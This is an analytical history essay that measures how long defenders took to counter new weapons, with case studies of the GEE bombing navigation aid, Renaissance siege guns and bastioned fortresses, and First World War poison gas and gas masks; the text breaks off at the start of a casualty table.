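# How long defenders took to counter new weapons, from siege guns to missiles and drones

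## What a vulnerability window is and how it is dated

When an armed force first uses a new means of attack in a war, its opponent usually has no defence ready. The opponent has to notice the weapon, work out how it functions, find a way to stop or blunt it, and get that defence to the places under attack. The vulnerability window is the time from the first effective use of a new means of attack until an effective defence is in place where it is needed. Heavy siege guns opened such a window in the fifteenth century, and poison gas opened one in 1915. Submarines, bombers, guided missiles and small drones opened others. Some closed within weeks, while others stayed open for decades.

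The length of a vulnerability window matters to both sides. An attacker who expects only a few months of advantage has to choose carefully when to begin and how many weapons to begin with. A defender who expects surprises has to decide how much to spend on being able to react quickly. Measuring the window in days requires a start date and an end date, and in most cases reasonable people could pick different ones.

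### Four dates

First effective use is the date a weapon first achieves a militarily significant result. Trials do not count, nor do isolated uses that change nothing. Without this rule, almost every window would start too early, because armed forces often test new equipment in combat before they have much of it.

Recognition of the threat comes when people with the authority to order a response understand that they face something new. This date tends to be the least well documented. A technician may understand the threat weeks before a general does, and the files that would show when each of them did may not survive the war. Recognition can also come before first effective use, if the attacker has already lost a test weapon in enemy territory.

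The first countermeasure is the earliest fielded measure that reduces the weapon's effect at all. Its date is often the easiest to establish, because its introduction is a single event that the attacking crews notice.

A vulnerability window closes when the defence becomes effective, meaning that the defender has fielded its measures so widely that the attacker can no longer achieve its main purpose without losing more than it will accept. Defences improve gradually, so two historians with the same documents could place this date months apart. The date also depends on the attacker, because a government that will accept heavy casualties keeps the window open longer than one that will not, even against identical defences. If the war ends before the defence becomes effective, the window has no closing date and historians can give only a minimum length.

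### GEE, 1940–1942

GEE, a British radio navigation system of the Second World War, can be dated unusually well. In this case Britain was the attacker and Germany the defender. By 1941 the Royal Air Force (RAF) was bombing Germany at night because it had lost too many aircraft in daylight raids, and its crews could not find their targets in the dark. An official study of more than six hundred bombing photographs from that summer found that only about 10 percent of the bombs meant for industry in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, fell within five miles of the target. *What It Takes to Win* (Stillion and Clark 2015), a study of contests between linked systems of sensors and weapons, describes this problem and its remedy, GEE, which the British had begun to develop in June 1940.

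Three ground stations in Britain, a master and two others, sent out synchronized radio pulses. The navigator measured how long after the master's pulses those of each other station arrived. Each time difference placed the aircraft on a known curve on the map, a hyperbola, and the aircraft was where the two curves crossed.

Near the stations the error was a few hundred yards. At the extreme range of 500 miles the curves met at a shallow angle, and according to *Aircraft Navigational Aids*, a chapter of an RAF technical manual, the navigator could at best place himself inside a diamond five miles long and three across. The aircraft only received signals, so any number of bombers could use the system at once. But defenders could jam the pulses reaching a bomber over the Ruhr with a nearby ground transmitter, because those pulses had come all the way from England.

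In July 1941 the RAF put a few pre-production GEE sets into Wellington bombers for trials. On 11 August it lost one of these aircraft over Germany, on the fourth mission there by any aircraft with GEE. Senior officers stopped the trials at once because they knew how much Britain had learned from German radio aids after similar trials the year before. They had all their bombers wired for GEE but held back the receivers until they had enough for a large part of the force. Meanwhile, as Stillion and Clark recount, the British mislabelled the cables, altered the signal to resemble ordinary radar, and broadcast decoy transmissions for an invented system called JAY.

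By February 1942 some 200 bombers had GEE sets. *Bomber Command and the Assault on Germany*, a chapter of Richards and Saunders's history of the wartime RAF, reports that on 14 February the Air Staff told the RAF's Bomber Command to strike with full force for six months, which was how long the Air Staff estimated the Germans would need to discover GEE and jam it.

The British first used GEE on a large scale on the night of 8 March, when 82 of the 211 bombers in a raid on Essen carried it. Each receiver had a demolition charge for the radio operator to set off before abandoning the aircraft, but by the end of the month the Germans had recovered an intact set. By late May they understood its purpose and had identified the ground transmissions that went with it. On 4 August, 149 days after the Essen raid, they jammed GEE for the first time. The glossary in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's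 *Journal 28* (2003) lists their ground jammer as Heinrich. By 1 December powerful jammers were so widespread that GEE was useless over Germany. The British had spent 21 months developing and deploying GEE, and it served its main purpose for less than nine months.

The Air Staff's forecast was good. The six months from the February order ended on 14 August, ten days after the first jamming.

### How the choice of dates changes the length

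The same events give very different lengths, depending on where the count starts and stops.

| Counting from | To the first jamming, 4 August 1942 | To GEE's uselessness over Germany, 1 December 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a trial aircraft, 11 August 1941 | 358 days | 477 days |
| First large-scale use, 8 March 1942 | 149 days | 268 days |
| German recovery of an intact set, end of March 1942 | about 126 days | about 245 days |
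| German understanding of the set, late May 1942 | about 70 days | about 190 days |

The longest of these figures is nearly seven times the shortest. All are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The bottom row measures how fast German engineers and factories worked once they understood the threat. The top row would be the right one only if the Germans had learned something useful from the wreck of August 1941, and later events suggest that they probably did not. The vulnerability window, as defined above, is the 268 days from first large-scale use to effective defence.

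Even that figure depends on a judgement about the opening date. The Essen raid of 8 March was disappointing. Most of the bombs fell on the southern outskirts or on neighbouring towns, the Krupp works were almost untouched, and none of the 43 successful photographs taken that night showed a recognisable feature of the target area. A strict reader might instead choose the raid on Kiel four nights later, when crews on a moonless night matched what similar forces had earlier managed only in bright moonlight, or the attack on Cologne the night after that, which damaged 1,691 houses by the local police's count. Either choice shortens the window by less than a week, so 8 March is close enough. But *Aircraft Navigational Aids* puts GEE's introduction into service in the early part of 1941, and using that date would lengthen the window by about a year.

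Analysts can switch between starting dates without noticing. Stillion and Clark chart the interval from an opponent's discovery of a new electronic system to the first countermeasure, but when they summarise the trend they measure from the system's introduction, giving averages of almost three months early in the war and about 45 days by the beginning of 1944. GEE was discovered about three weeks after its introduction. If a defender captured a weapon during its trials, discovery would come before introduction, possibly by most of a year.

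The date a vulnerability window closes depends on where the weapon or system was used and for what purpose. Jamming made GEE useless over Germany, where the British most wanted it for finding targets, but did not put the whole system out of use. The RAF manual lists five chains of GEE stations in Britain, covering approaches from the Bay of Biscay to Norway, and gives a range of 450 miles for an aircraft at 15,000 feet without jamming. The closing date would be different, if there was one at all, for German efforts to stop GEE from guiding bombers home across the North Sea.

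### Five stages of delay

The defender's delay breaks down into five kinds of work. The defender must *detect* that something new is happening, *understand* how it works, *design* a counter, *produce* it in sufficient numbers, and *deploy* it and *train* people to use it. If each stage waits for the one before, the length of the window, W, is simply the sum:

W = t(detect) + t(understand) + t(design) + t(produce) + t(deploy and train)

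In practice W is usually smaller than this sum, for two reasons. The first is that the stages overlap. Engineers can begin work on a jammer as soon as they know a signal's frequency, before anyone knows what the signal is for. A factory can tool up for a design that is still in testing, at the risk of building the wrong thing, and crews can train on the first few sets while the rest are being built. The overlap is limited, because nobody can study a weapon before noticing it, and a defence that needs a hundred sites is not complete until the hundredth set exists.

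The other reason is a head start. Any stage that the defender finishes before the weapon's first effective use does not count toward the window. This is why the RAF was alarmed when one Wellington went missing, and kept its receivers in store for months even though its crews badly needed them.

W can also grow if the attacker changes the weapon in response to the first countermeasure, because the defender then has to return to an earlier stage and repeat part of the work.

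The dates for GEE fit the scheme fairly well. Detection took at most 23 days, if it ended when the Germans recovered an intact receiver. Understanding took about eight more weeks. Design and the production of the first jammers together took about ten weeks, but the known dates do not show how long each took. The Germans spent the remaining 17 weeks, from the first jamming until GEE was useless over Germany, mainly producing and deploying jammers in quantity, though they may also have been improving the design.

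A history that stopped at the first countermeasure, on 4 August, would leave out about 44 percent of the window. The breakdown also roughly shows where faster work would have helped the Germans most. If their analysts had understood the captured receiver in half the time, and the later steps had taken as long as they did, the window would have been about four weeks, or a tenth, shorter. Halving the 17 weeks it took to spread the jammers would have saved more than twice as much time. These proportions come from one radio aid and would differ for a weapon whose workings were harder to understand.

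### The offense-defense balance

International relations scholars use a broader concept, the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to succeed. Many of them hold that war is more likely when attack is cheap. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), defined the balance as the ratio between the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender has spent 100 million and an attacker would need 300 million to break through, the ratio is three to one and defence has the advantage. Jack Levy, in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), had found that earlier writers used the term variously to mean the ease of conquering territory, the characteristics of particular weapons, the resources each side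 had to spend, or the incentive to strike first. He concluded that the concept was too vague and too broad to be useful in theory. Glaser and Kaufmann answered this long-standing complaint by arguing that a careful definition removes the vagueness, and that military analysts already make the necessary estimates whenever they assess how a campaign between two particular states would go.

Their definition answers much of the complaint about vagueness, but the balance between two countries is still hard to measure. An analyst has to estimate what it would cost one to take territory from the other, in a war that may never happen, after allowing for geography and every important weapon on both sides. A vulnerability window is much narrower, since it concerns only one means of attack and the measures against it. Its dates come from events that took place, such as a raid or the first night of jamming.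 Levy's objection still partly applies to the closing date, because "effective" is a matter of degree. But the disagreement is over weeks or months, and a sceptic can dispute a specific date and propose another.

This narrowness means that the closing of a window does not show which side was gaining overall. During 1942, while the Germans were learning to jam GEE, Bomber Command replaced most of its older aircraft with four-engined bombers. According to *Bomber Command and the Assault on Germany*, this raised the force's bomb-carrying capacity by nearly 70 percent. By the end of January 1943, its leading crews were also using a new airborne radar that the Germans could not jam.

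## Siege guns and the bastioned fortress, 1450–1530

Estimates of how long defenders took to counter siege guns can differ by decades, compared with days or months for GEE, because heavy guns had been bringing down walls for at least forty years before the invasion that made them notorious. In the autumn of 1494, Charles VIII of France led an army into Italy to claim the kingdom of Naples, with guns that horses could pull at the pace of a marching army. Over the next four decades, Italian engineers responded by spreading a new type of fortress that became known as the *trace italienne*, which was low and backed with earth, with pointed projections called bastions.

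### Tall walls and iron shot

Medieval builders worried more about ladders than about battering. Height is the best protection against climbers, but Devereaux explains in *Fortification, Part IV* that with a fixed supply of stone and labour, a higher wall must be thinner. European masons typically built two stone faces and packed rubble between them. Catapults could knock the battlements off such a wall but seldom breached it. Cannon could hit it near the base until it cracked, and the weight of the wall above then helped bring it down. Chinese cities were less vulnerable because their walls were thick banks of rammed earth faced with stone. Their builders had other threats in mind, but these walls could already absorb cannon shot.

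Italian states had owned very large guns for decades. *The Munitions of the Republic* (Ansani, 2017) describes the Neapolitana, a bronze gun in four sections. It weighed 9.2 tonnes and fired a stone ball of 130 kilograms. These guns, called bombards, were slow to move and fire. In 1464 three of them took a month to reach Genoa, at about two kilometres a day. The Neapolitan heavy guns at the siege of Otranto in 1480 averaged seven shots a day. A well-garrisoned town could therefore hold out for a long time. Ficarolo resisted for two months in the early 1480s, and Pietrasanta resisted through the autumn of 1484.

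A French cannon of 1494 was a single bronze casting that weighed two to four tonnes and fired a 22-kilogram iron ball. Because iron is almost three times as dense as building stone, the ball was only about 18 centimetres across, compared with roughly 46 for the Neapolitana's stone ball. The two balls had about the same weight per square centimetre of wall struck, and the iron one did not shatter, so the French got a comparable blow from a gun less than half as heavy. Two lugs on the barrel, called trunnions, held it on a wheeled carriage and let the crew aim it up or down. The crew fired the gun from that same carriage, while a bombard's crew had to assemble the barrel and settle it on a timber bed.

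### The march to Naples

Charles's train had forty or fifty guns when it reached Tuscany, but only a dozen or so could do much damage to a wall. Ansani lists eight or nine cannons, four culverins (longer guns that fired a 13-kilogram iron ball) and at least thirty falcons, which fired about four kilograms of lead and were useful against men. Most of the guns were therefore too light to count as siege guns, although McGaha, in *Cannon and Fortresses in Early Modern Europe*, follows the historian Geoffrey Parker in giving the king 18,000 men and forty siege guns.

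The army rarely had to use them. According to Ansani, it besieged a resisting castle only five times. The strongholds below, all on its route, fell in different ways.

| Stronghold | Date | How long it held | How it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordano | 20 October 1494 | One day | Guns fired from morning until night, and the attackers sacked the town |
| Solarolo | Nine days later | One shot | It surrendered after a culverin missed |
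| Sarzana and Sarzanello | Autumn 1494 | Until a political settlement | Piero de' Medici, the ruler of Florence, gave way to Charles |
| Montefortino | Early 1495 | One assault | Chroniclers disagree about whether the guns fired |
| Monte San Giovanni | February 1495 | Eight hours of shelling | Infantry stormed the breach and killed everyone inside |
| Three castles in Naples | Early 1495 | Up to twenty days | They surrendered, the largest without serious damage |

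A French and Milanese detachment with at least 22 guns took Mordano. Its conduct afterwards may have mattered as much as the bombardment. Italian mercenary captains avoided heavy casualties, and their sieges usually left time for a negotiated end. *The Romagna campaign of 1494* (Clough, 1995) contrasts this with the French practice of giving no quarter and attacking civilians. A garrison commander that winter had to consider both faster guns and the new likelihood of a massacre if he lost. Solarolo surrendered after a single stray shot, which suggests that fear played a large part, but the chronicles do not make it possible to separate the effect of the guns from that of the threat of massacre.

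The Italians had warning of the French guns 28 months before Mordano. In June 1492 the Venetian ambassador Zaccaria Contarini told his senate that the guns fired iron shot from carts and demolished walls much faster than Italian bombards. Naples saw the threat clearly enough to agree a contract for new defences in January 1494 and levy 60,000 ducats to pay for them. But construction was delayed until October, as Clough records, and Charles was in the city by February 1495.

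### How the new fortress worked

Engineers first responded by making the wall lower and much thicker and backing it with a large bank of earth. Earth shifts when hit instead of cracking like masonry, and solid balls, which did not explode, buried themselves in it. Masons built buttresses inside the bank, at right angles to the front, so that the rampart could stand even after guns had shot away its outer face.

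Loose soil did not reliably stop cannonballs. At Padua in 1509 a ball passed through thirty feet of loosely laid parapet and took off the arm of Zitolo da Perugia, one of the defending captains. Later in the century the engineer Francesco de' Marchi found in firing tests that twenty feet of well-packed earth stopped the heaviest iron balls at a hundred paces. According to Pepper (2000), in *Sword and Spade*, builders set up a frame of heavy timbers, laid bundles of twigs across it in layers, and rammed sieved earth and brushwood between the layers. They sieved the earth to remove stones, which a cannonball could turn into missiles.

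A low wall is easier to climb, but a broad ditch in front restored some of the lost height and hid the base of the wall from distant guns. The glacis, a gentle slope of earth that builders could add on the far side of the ditch, gave the wall more cover and left attackers exposed as they walked up it. Even so, defenders now depended on firepower to keep ladders away, so they needed a clear shot at every metre of ground along the foot of the wall.

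Medieval towers could not fully cover one another with flanking fire. In a square castle with a round tower at each corner, defenders on the neighbouring towers could fire along the two walls that met at a corner, but their lines of fire only grazed the sides of the tower there. They could not reach a wedge of ground in front of it. If the two lines met at a right angle, the wedge extended beyond the tower by about 0.4 times the tower's radius, or about four metres for a tower with a radius of ten metres. Miners could shelter there and dig under the wall.

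The angled bastion removes this dead ground by extending the fortress to fill the wedge. Its two outer sides, the faces, follow the neighbouring bastions' lines of fire and meet in a point, so an attacker who reaches either face is exposed to their fire. Two shorter sides, the flanks, join the bastion to the main wall, and guns in them sweep the ditch in front of that wall and the face of the next bastion. Each bastion therefore depends on the ones beside it. The slanting faces also tended to deflect shot. Unlike most medieval towers, a bastion had room for heavy guns, so the defenders could fire back at the besiegers' batteries.

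### From earth banks to finished circuits

Defenders first countered siege guns with improvised earthworks. In the summer of 1500, French guns on loan to Florence knocked down a stretch of Pisa's medieval wall. The Pisans had dug a ditch and heaped up a rampart behind it, and the troops who climbed through the breach failed to take this second line. The besiegers soon left. The earthworks needed spades and labour but no new design.

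Padua was a larger test. Venice had lost most of its mainland territory in 1509 to an alliance that included France and the Holy Roman Emperor, Maximilian I. Maximilian besieged the city that September with a powerful artillery train, but the Venetians had strengthened it against guns. *Fortress Under Fire* (Albert, 2026) lists lower and thicker walls, banks of earth, and bastions among the new measures of these years. Maximilian's guns made breaches, but his assaults failed and he gave up after about two weeks.

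Earthworks suited an emergency because builders could finish them quickly. At Siena in April 1554, during a later war, the defenders took three days to prepare a small fort for defense, with a perimeter of some 400 feet. Permanent works took far longer. Verona's took from the mid-1520s to the 1560s, even with Venetian money and political pressure behind them. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, the first place with bastions all the way round its wall was Civitavecchia, the papal navy's port, in 1520.

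Lucca took 137 years to rebuild its defenses against siege guns. It began thickening its medieval walls with earth in 1513, then spent nine years building round gun towers that were out of date by the time they were finished. It started again with bastions in the 1540s. Near the end of the century, Alessandro Farnese, Spain's governor of the Low Countries and a leading expert on sieges, reviewed the plans for completing the circuit. He thought a modern attack would take the city within four days, because stretches of the old wall still ran between the new bastions. The last works date from 1650.

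Lucca was a small state that relied on visiting experts, but Pepper considers slow progress normal. A ruler with enough labourers could build a single fortress much faster. Florence built the Fortezza da Basso, a large citadel, in 20 months in 1534 and 1535, with up to 1,500 labourers on the site.

### The cost of a circuit, and the fall of Siena

In the 1540s the papacy planned 18 bastions for the walls of Rome, at an estimated 450,000 scudi. (McGaha describes these as 18 separate fortresses, but Pepper's account shows they were parts of one circuit.) That was 25,000 scudi per bastion, but the first one cost 40,000. The papacy abandoned the plan and modernised less than a fifth of the perimeter. McGaha puts the yearly income of Venice, one of the richest states in Italy, at 1,150,000 ducats. If a scudo was worth roughly a ducat, the estimate for Rome was almost 40 percent of that.

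Costs on this scale favoured the attacker, who could move one train of guns from town to town while each town had to pay for its own walls.

Between 1527 and 1532 the republic of Siena added small bastions at half a dozen points on its medieval wall, the largest of which cost only 2,000 scudi. In 1550 the Spanish, who then dominated the city, started a citadel and tried to make the Sienese pay for it. The Sienese rebelled in July 1552, captured the citadel when it was about two-thirds complete, and spent the following months finishing the side that faced outward. They required the entire able-bodied population to work unpaid days digging. Early in 1553 they began three detached forts, and they also fortified provincial towns.

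When Spanish and Florentine troops reached Siena in January 1554, the republic had too little money left to hire an army that could drive them off. Its ramparts kept the besiegers out for fifteen months, until starvation forced the city to surrender in April 1555.

The historian Judith Hook argued in 1977 that the strain of paying for fortifications contributed directly to the end of Siena's independence. The sequence of events supports her, but Pepper points out that the total cost of the citadel cannot be calculated because the labour was partly paid and partly forced, so we cannot tell how many soldiers the same money would have hired.

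### When did the window open?

The classic account of French siege guns in the 1494 invasion of Italy comes from Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine statesman who lived through the invasion and wrote its history some forty years later. He claimed that the guns did in a few hours what had once taken as many days in Italy. Taylor wrote in *The Art of War in Italy 1494-1529* (1921) that French artillery mastered the Italian fortresses with "surprising swiftness", and Parker made the invasion a turning point in *The Military Revolution* (1988). The University of Oxford's *French invasion of Italy, 1494* goes further and counts eight chief strongholds of northern Italy destroyed in little over a year. That count is hard to reconcile with the chronicles, in which few places fought at all.

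Critics who doubt the guns' importance point to those surrenders. In a study of the castles on Charles's route, which Ansani discusses, Pepper recommended "healthy skepticism" about the guns and showed that the king did not blast his way to Naples. Most places surrendered because of changes of alliance, popular revolts and the collapse of Neapolitan authority. This argument is convincing for the campaign as a whole, but it explains Monte San Giovanni less well. Eight hours of fire opened a breach there, whereas earlier Italian sieges had often lasted weeks.

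Another objection is that Italians were already developing the new defence before the French arrived, although their designs were ahead of their finished and garrisoned fortresses. *Defending Renaissance Italy* (Carter, 2013) places the origin of the *trace italienne* in mid-fifteenth-century Italy, and *Fortification Renaissance* (Vigus, 2013) traces the angled bastion back to Greek and Roman writings and Byzantine building. Francesco di Giorgio, a Sienese engineer, set out the main principles in a treatise in the last quarter of the fifteenth century. The fortress that Florence built at Sarzana between 1487 and 1492 had pointed outworks, though its corner towers were still round, and its garrison was short of food, ammunition and gunners when the French arrived.

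The objection that guns were breaching walls long before 1494 affects the dates more. Henry V of England used twelve cannon to force the surrender of Harfleur, in Normandy, in 1415. The Ottomans fired some 5,000 shots at the walls of Constantinople in 1453 and took the city.

The closing date is also uncertain. It could be 1500, when a countermeasure at Pisa first defeated a major attack with the new guns; 1509, when Padua, a large city, held out against a full siege train; or about 1530, when bastions were becoming the accepted way to build. Brunelli and Boerio, in *Bastioned Fortifications in Central Italy (16th–17th Centuries)*, find that contemporaries were calling the new works *alla moderna*, "in the modern manner", by the 1520s at the latest. In the same volume, Aritz Díez Oronoz warns against treating this history as steady progress towards the pentagonal bastion, since engineers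 tried several designs that seemed equally sound at the time.

| Counting from | To Pisa, 1500 | To Padua, 1509 | To about 1530 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harfleur, 1415 | 85 years | 94 years | about 115 years |
| Constantinople, 1453 | 47 years | 56 years | about 77 years |
| Mordano, October 1494 | under 6 years | 15 years | about 36 years |

The right row depends on what counts as the new weapon. If it is any gun that can breach a major wall, the window opened by 1453. If it is the mobile siege train firing iron shot, the window opened for Italian defenders at Mordano in 1494. The second definition seems better, because the older bombards had still left most Italian towns time to hold out or negotiate. Padua is too early to mark the end of the window, since one well-defended city did not protect the others. Counting from 1494 to 1530 gives about 36 years, but some cities took longer. In 1530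 Lucca still had only its round towers, and Rome had not begun to refortify.

The guns spread much faster. The Florentine founder Francesco Telli cast his first cannon on the French pattern in March 1495, about five months after Mordano. The city's workshops made 57 more guns between April 1497 and November 1498.

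## Poison gas and the gas mask, 1915–1918

Soldiers facing poison gas had a first countermeasure within two days because it needed only a wet cloth, whereas Italian cities spent decades building bastions. Within eleven weeks, every British soldier in France had a hood that kept out chlorine. Germany then introduced phosgene and later mustard gas, and each exposed a weakness in the masks already in use.

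### The release at Ypres

Both sides had tried tear gas before April 1915, but it had so little effect that these trials do not count as the first effective use of gas. In October 1914, German guns shelled British-Indian troops with an irritant, and the troops did not notice it. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led the German programme, proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it over the enemy's trenches. German troops carried the heavy cylinders into their front line near Ypres, in Belgium, waited two weeks for the right wind, and then had to move 6,000 of them from the south of the town to the north (Jones, 2015, *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*).

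Late in the afternoon of 22 April they opened the valves along a six-kilometre front. Jones gives the quantity as 150 tonnes, about 25 kilograms per metre. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, gives 160 tons.

Chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so the cloud sank into the trenches. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* explains that the gas reacts with moisture in the airways to form hydrochloric acid. A badly gassed man's lungs fill with fluid, oxygen can no longer reach his blood, and he suffocates. According to *Wartime toxicology*, chlorine irritates the eyes and mouth at one to three parts per million, affects the lungs at 15, and can kill within half an hour at about 430. A mask that stopped only nine-tenths of the gas could therefore turn a fatal exposure into an injury.

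The French reservists and North African troops in the gas cloud's path had no protection, and most fled. By nightfall the Germans had gained two and a half miles, their largest advance since trench warfare began. But their high command did not trust the new weapon and had no reserves ready to exploit the gap.

Estimates of the casualties vary. Joy, in *Historical Aspects of Medical Defense Against Chemical Warfare*, gives perhaps 800 dead and 2,500 to 3,000 incapacitated. Fitzgerald gives more than 1,000 dead and about 4,000 wounded. Jones thinks the number of deaths is impossible to calculate but may lie between 800 and 1,400. He attributes the figure of 5,000 dead, which many accounts still repeat, to Allied propaganda. The lower estimates are more plausible, because the Germans who occupied the French positions reported finding few bodies. Joy also estimates that 15,000 men in all were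 in the cloud's path, so 5,000 deaths would be a third of them.

At least two German deserters had described the plan to the French beforehand and shown them simple masks. Allied commanders did little about it because earlier chemical weapons had been weak.

### Wet pads and the Hypo helmet

The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hypo Helmet* recounts that when the Germans released chlorine again on 24 April, Canadian troops were soon ordered to hold cloth soaked in water or urine over their faces. Volunteers in Britain made over a million cotton pads, which were sent to the army in late April. Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915* reprints a June report that the pads failed in dense gas. The Australian War Memorial's *Black Veil respirator* calls the home-made pads almost useless, because they did nothing when dry and became airtight when soaked. On 3 May the army issued another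 30,000 pads, soaked in sodium bicarbonate, a mild alkali that absorbs chlorine.

Jones rates these early masks more highly. The Germans made nine more chlorine attacks during the month-long battle but won only a few short lengths of trench, which he credits to the stubborn resistance of soldiers with soaked pads over their mouths. The defenders were probably also helped by knowing what the cloud was, but that effect can't be separated from the effect of the pads.

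The Black Veil respirator reached nearly all British troops by 20 May, four weeks after the first attack. It held a wad of loose cotton waste, which a man could breathe through even when it was wet, inside a strip of veiling that he tied round his head. The cotton was soaked in a solution of sodium thiosulphate, which turned chlorine into harmless chloride; sodium carbonate, which neutralised the acid this produced; and glycerine, which kept the cotton moist. The mask worked for about five minutes, but a gas cloud could take half an hour to pass. The wearer also could not shout orders through it. *Prophylaxis against Asphyxiating Gases* (1916), a medical note with a similar recipe, reports that English officers who took off their masks to give commands suffocated almost at once.

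Cluny Macpherson, a medical officer from Newfoundland, replaced the pad with a flannel bag that covered the whole head and tucked into the tunic. It used much the same chemicals as the pad but protected the eyes and left no gap around the nose and mouth. He and a colleague sent the design to the War Office in the first week of May. The army issued 2.5 million of these Hypo helmets in June, and by 6 July every British soldier in France had one.

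The Hypo helmet had a fragile window. Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas* notes that it also had no valve, so the wearer had to force every breath through the flannel. Its chemicals stopped chlorine but, according to The National Interest's *Millions of Gas Masks Were Made in World War I*, not phosgene.

### Phosgene and the limits of cloth

Phosgene burns the deeper parts of the lungs, and a man who has breathed it may feel well for hours before his lungs fill with fluid. Jones calls it about a hundred times as toxic as chlorine, while Arming All Sides gives a figure of six. Fitzgerald's table of lethal concentrations implies that it is seven times as toxic for a half-hour exposure and eleven times for ten minutes. His figures are the most useful because they state the length of exposure.

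Germany used chlorine with a little phosgene against Russian and French troops from the end of May 1915, so the British had months of warning. They soaked a new hood, the P helmet, in sodium phenate, which absorbs both gases. The new hoods had a valve tube that let the wearer breathe out without filling the hood with carbon dioxide (Iarocci 2009, *"A Unique Art"*).

The Germans first released phosgene against British troops on 19 December 1915, near Ypres, in a cloud that was about one-fifth phosgene. A prisoner had revealed the plan two weeks earlier, and the British had sentries standing by gongs and horns. The British held their line, but their doctors counted 1,069 gas casualties, of whom 120 died. Three-quarters of the casualties came from one division, where some men in the support trenches were asleep when the gas arrived.

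Stronger concentrations of phosgene still got through the P helmet, so the British added hexamine, a chemical that reacts with phosgene, creating the PH helmet. Roads to the Great War's *The PH Helmet Respirator* (2016) dates the change to October 1915 but reports that the army began dipping all its hoods in the new mixture only in January 1916. Canadian troops began receiving PH helmets in February and generally had them that spring, according to Iarocci.

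The Germans responded with denser gas clouds. At Hulluch, in northern France, on 27 April 1916, the gas was so concentrated that it overcame the PH helmet and caused 1,260 casualties in the 16th (Irish) Division. Rumours blamed the men for poor gas discipline, but Royal Irish's *16th (Irish) Division Gassed, Battle of Hulluch* considers this unjust. Men with the new box respirators had fared better, so the British army sped up their production.

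### The box respirator

Edward Harrison, a pharmaceutical chemist who had enlisted as a private, began work on a different kind of mask in July 1915. Jones writes in *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas* that the list of gases Germany might use exceeded 70 at one point, and that the War Office hoped to counter them all by improving the cloth hood. Harrison's team instead packed layers of chemicals into a box, at first a converted army water bottle. A box could hold far more absorbent than a layer of flannel, and the team could change the contents when a new gas appeared.

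The most promising filling was a granule of soda lime and permanganate that Bertram Lambert had developed at Oxford. It protected against a wide range of gases but crumbled into a dust that choked the wearer, and it stopped working when the chemists hardened it. After 49 attempts, Harrison found a formula that was both hard and effective.

By the end of 1915 the team had a working design, the Large Box Respirator. The army issued 200,000 of them to gunners and machine gunners between February and June 1916 but thought them too bulky for the infantry. It began general issue of a compact version, the Small Box Respirator, in August 1916, and all the troops had one by January 1917. The filter sat in a bag on the soldier's chest, and a hose connected it to a mouthpiece inside the face piece. A clip closed his nose, so the air he breathed had to pass through the filter even if the face piece leaked.

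Harrison's team took about six months to invent the mask, and the army took at least another twelve to give one to every man. The much simpler Hypo helmet also took longer to issue than to invent. It was designed within about two weeks of the first attack but took two months to reach all the troops. Faster chemical research alone would have saved the British relatively little time.

Soldiers also had to be trained to fit a mask within seconds, because one breath of dense gas made a man cough so hard that he could barely get it on. By December 1915 an officer in each corps watched the wind, and when it was favourable for gas, troops wore their hoods rolled up on their heads and tested them every twelve hours. The training stage has no clear end date, because recruits kept arriving and each new mask needed a new drill.

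Other armies chose different designs. The German mask, with an activated charcoal filter fixed directly to the face piece, was more compact than the British one, but Iarocci notes that the filter's weight could pull the mask away from the skin and let gas in. The French M2 was a pad of many layers of treated cloth. Fitzgerald calls it notoriously unreliable, although French troops wore it until the end of the war. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Russia issued the Zelinsky-Kummant mask during 1916, after heavy losses to gas the year before.

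German troops hardly ever faced chlorine unprotected. Britain took five months to copy the German weapon, about as long as Florence had taken to copy the French cannon, and first used it at Loos on 25 September 1915. By then all the German defenders had masks. The gas reportedly killed seven British soldiers and no Germans.

### Mustard gas

Mustard gas is an oily liquid that evaporates slowly and burns any living tissue it touches. British chemists tested it on cats in 1916 and rejected it as not lethal enough. German trials raised the same doubt, but Haber valued how long it stayed on the ground. The Germans first used it against Ypres, where the British were preparing an offensive, on the night of 12 July 1917. German guns fired 50,000 shells into the town, which together held 125 tonnes of the liquid. The Germans reported that the British guns were almost silent for the next two days.

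The Small Box Respirator kept the vapour out of the eyes and lungs but left the rest of the body exposed. Blisters formed where men sweated most, which even the Germans had not expected. The smell was faint and the pain came hours later, so many men did not know they needed a mask. Stack, Coombs and Rolfe, in a report reprinted in *Wisdom from the past*, found that 53 of 67 early patients had used gas helmets. The doctors did not see the men whom masks had kept out of hospital, so this does not show that masks were useless.

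A full defence against mustard gas needed protective clothing, bleaching powder for the ground, and clean uniforms close to the front. According to Fitzgerald's table, a man had three minutes to get the liquid off his skin. In August 1918 Sergeant Sawyer Spence lay in a contaminated shell hole and felt nothing. Medics took 24 hours to realise that the liquid had soaked his uniform, and he reached hospital with one whole side of his back and legs blistered and septic. At one point that year some 30,000 British soldiers were in hospital with mustard gas injuries. Allied troops learned to avoid the worst of it, but the British still had up to 4,000 new cases a week during September and October.

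| Gas | First effective use against British and allied troops | First countermeasure | Effective defence | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 22 April 1915 | Wet cloth, 24 April 1915 | Hypo helmet, 6 July 1915 | 75 days |
| Phosgene | 19 December 1915 (against the British) | P helmet, autumn 1915 | Small Box Respirator, January 1917 | About 13 months |
| Mustard gas | 12 July 1917 | Small Box Respirator, already in use | None by the armistice of 11 November 1918 | At least 487 days |

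The phosgene entry is the most debatable. If the purpose of a gas cloud was to break the line, the British already had an effective defence when the attack came on 19 December, because their troops held. But clouds went on killing and wearing down defenders until the box respirator was in general use, so the window is longer if that was the purpose. The chlorine window would be only 28 days if it ended with the Black Veil, but five minutes of protection seems too little to count as an effective defence.

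### More casualties, fewer deaths

The share of gas casualties who died fell from about one in five at Ypres to about one in ninety in the last sixteen months of the war.

| Attack or period | Gas casualties | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
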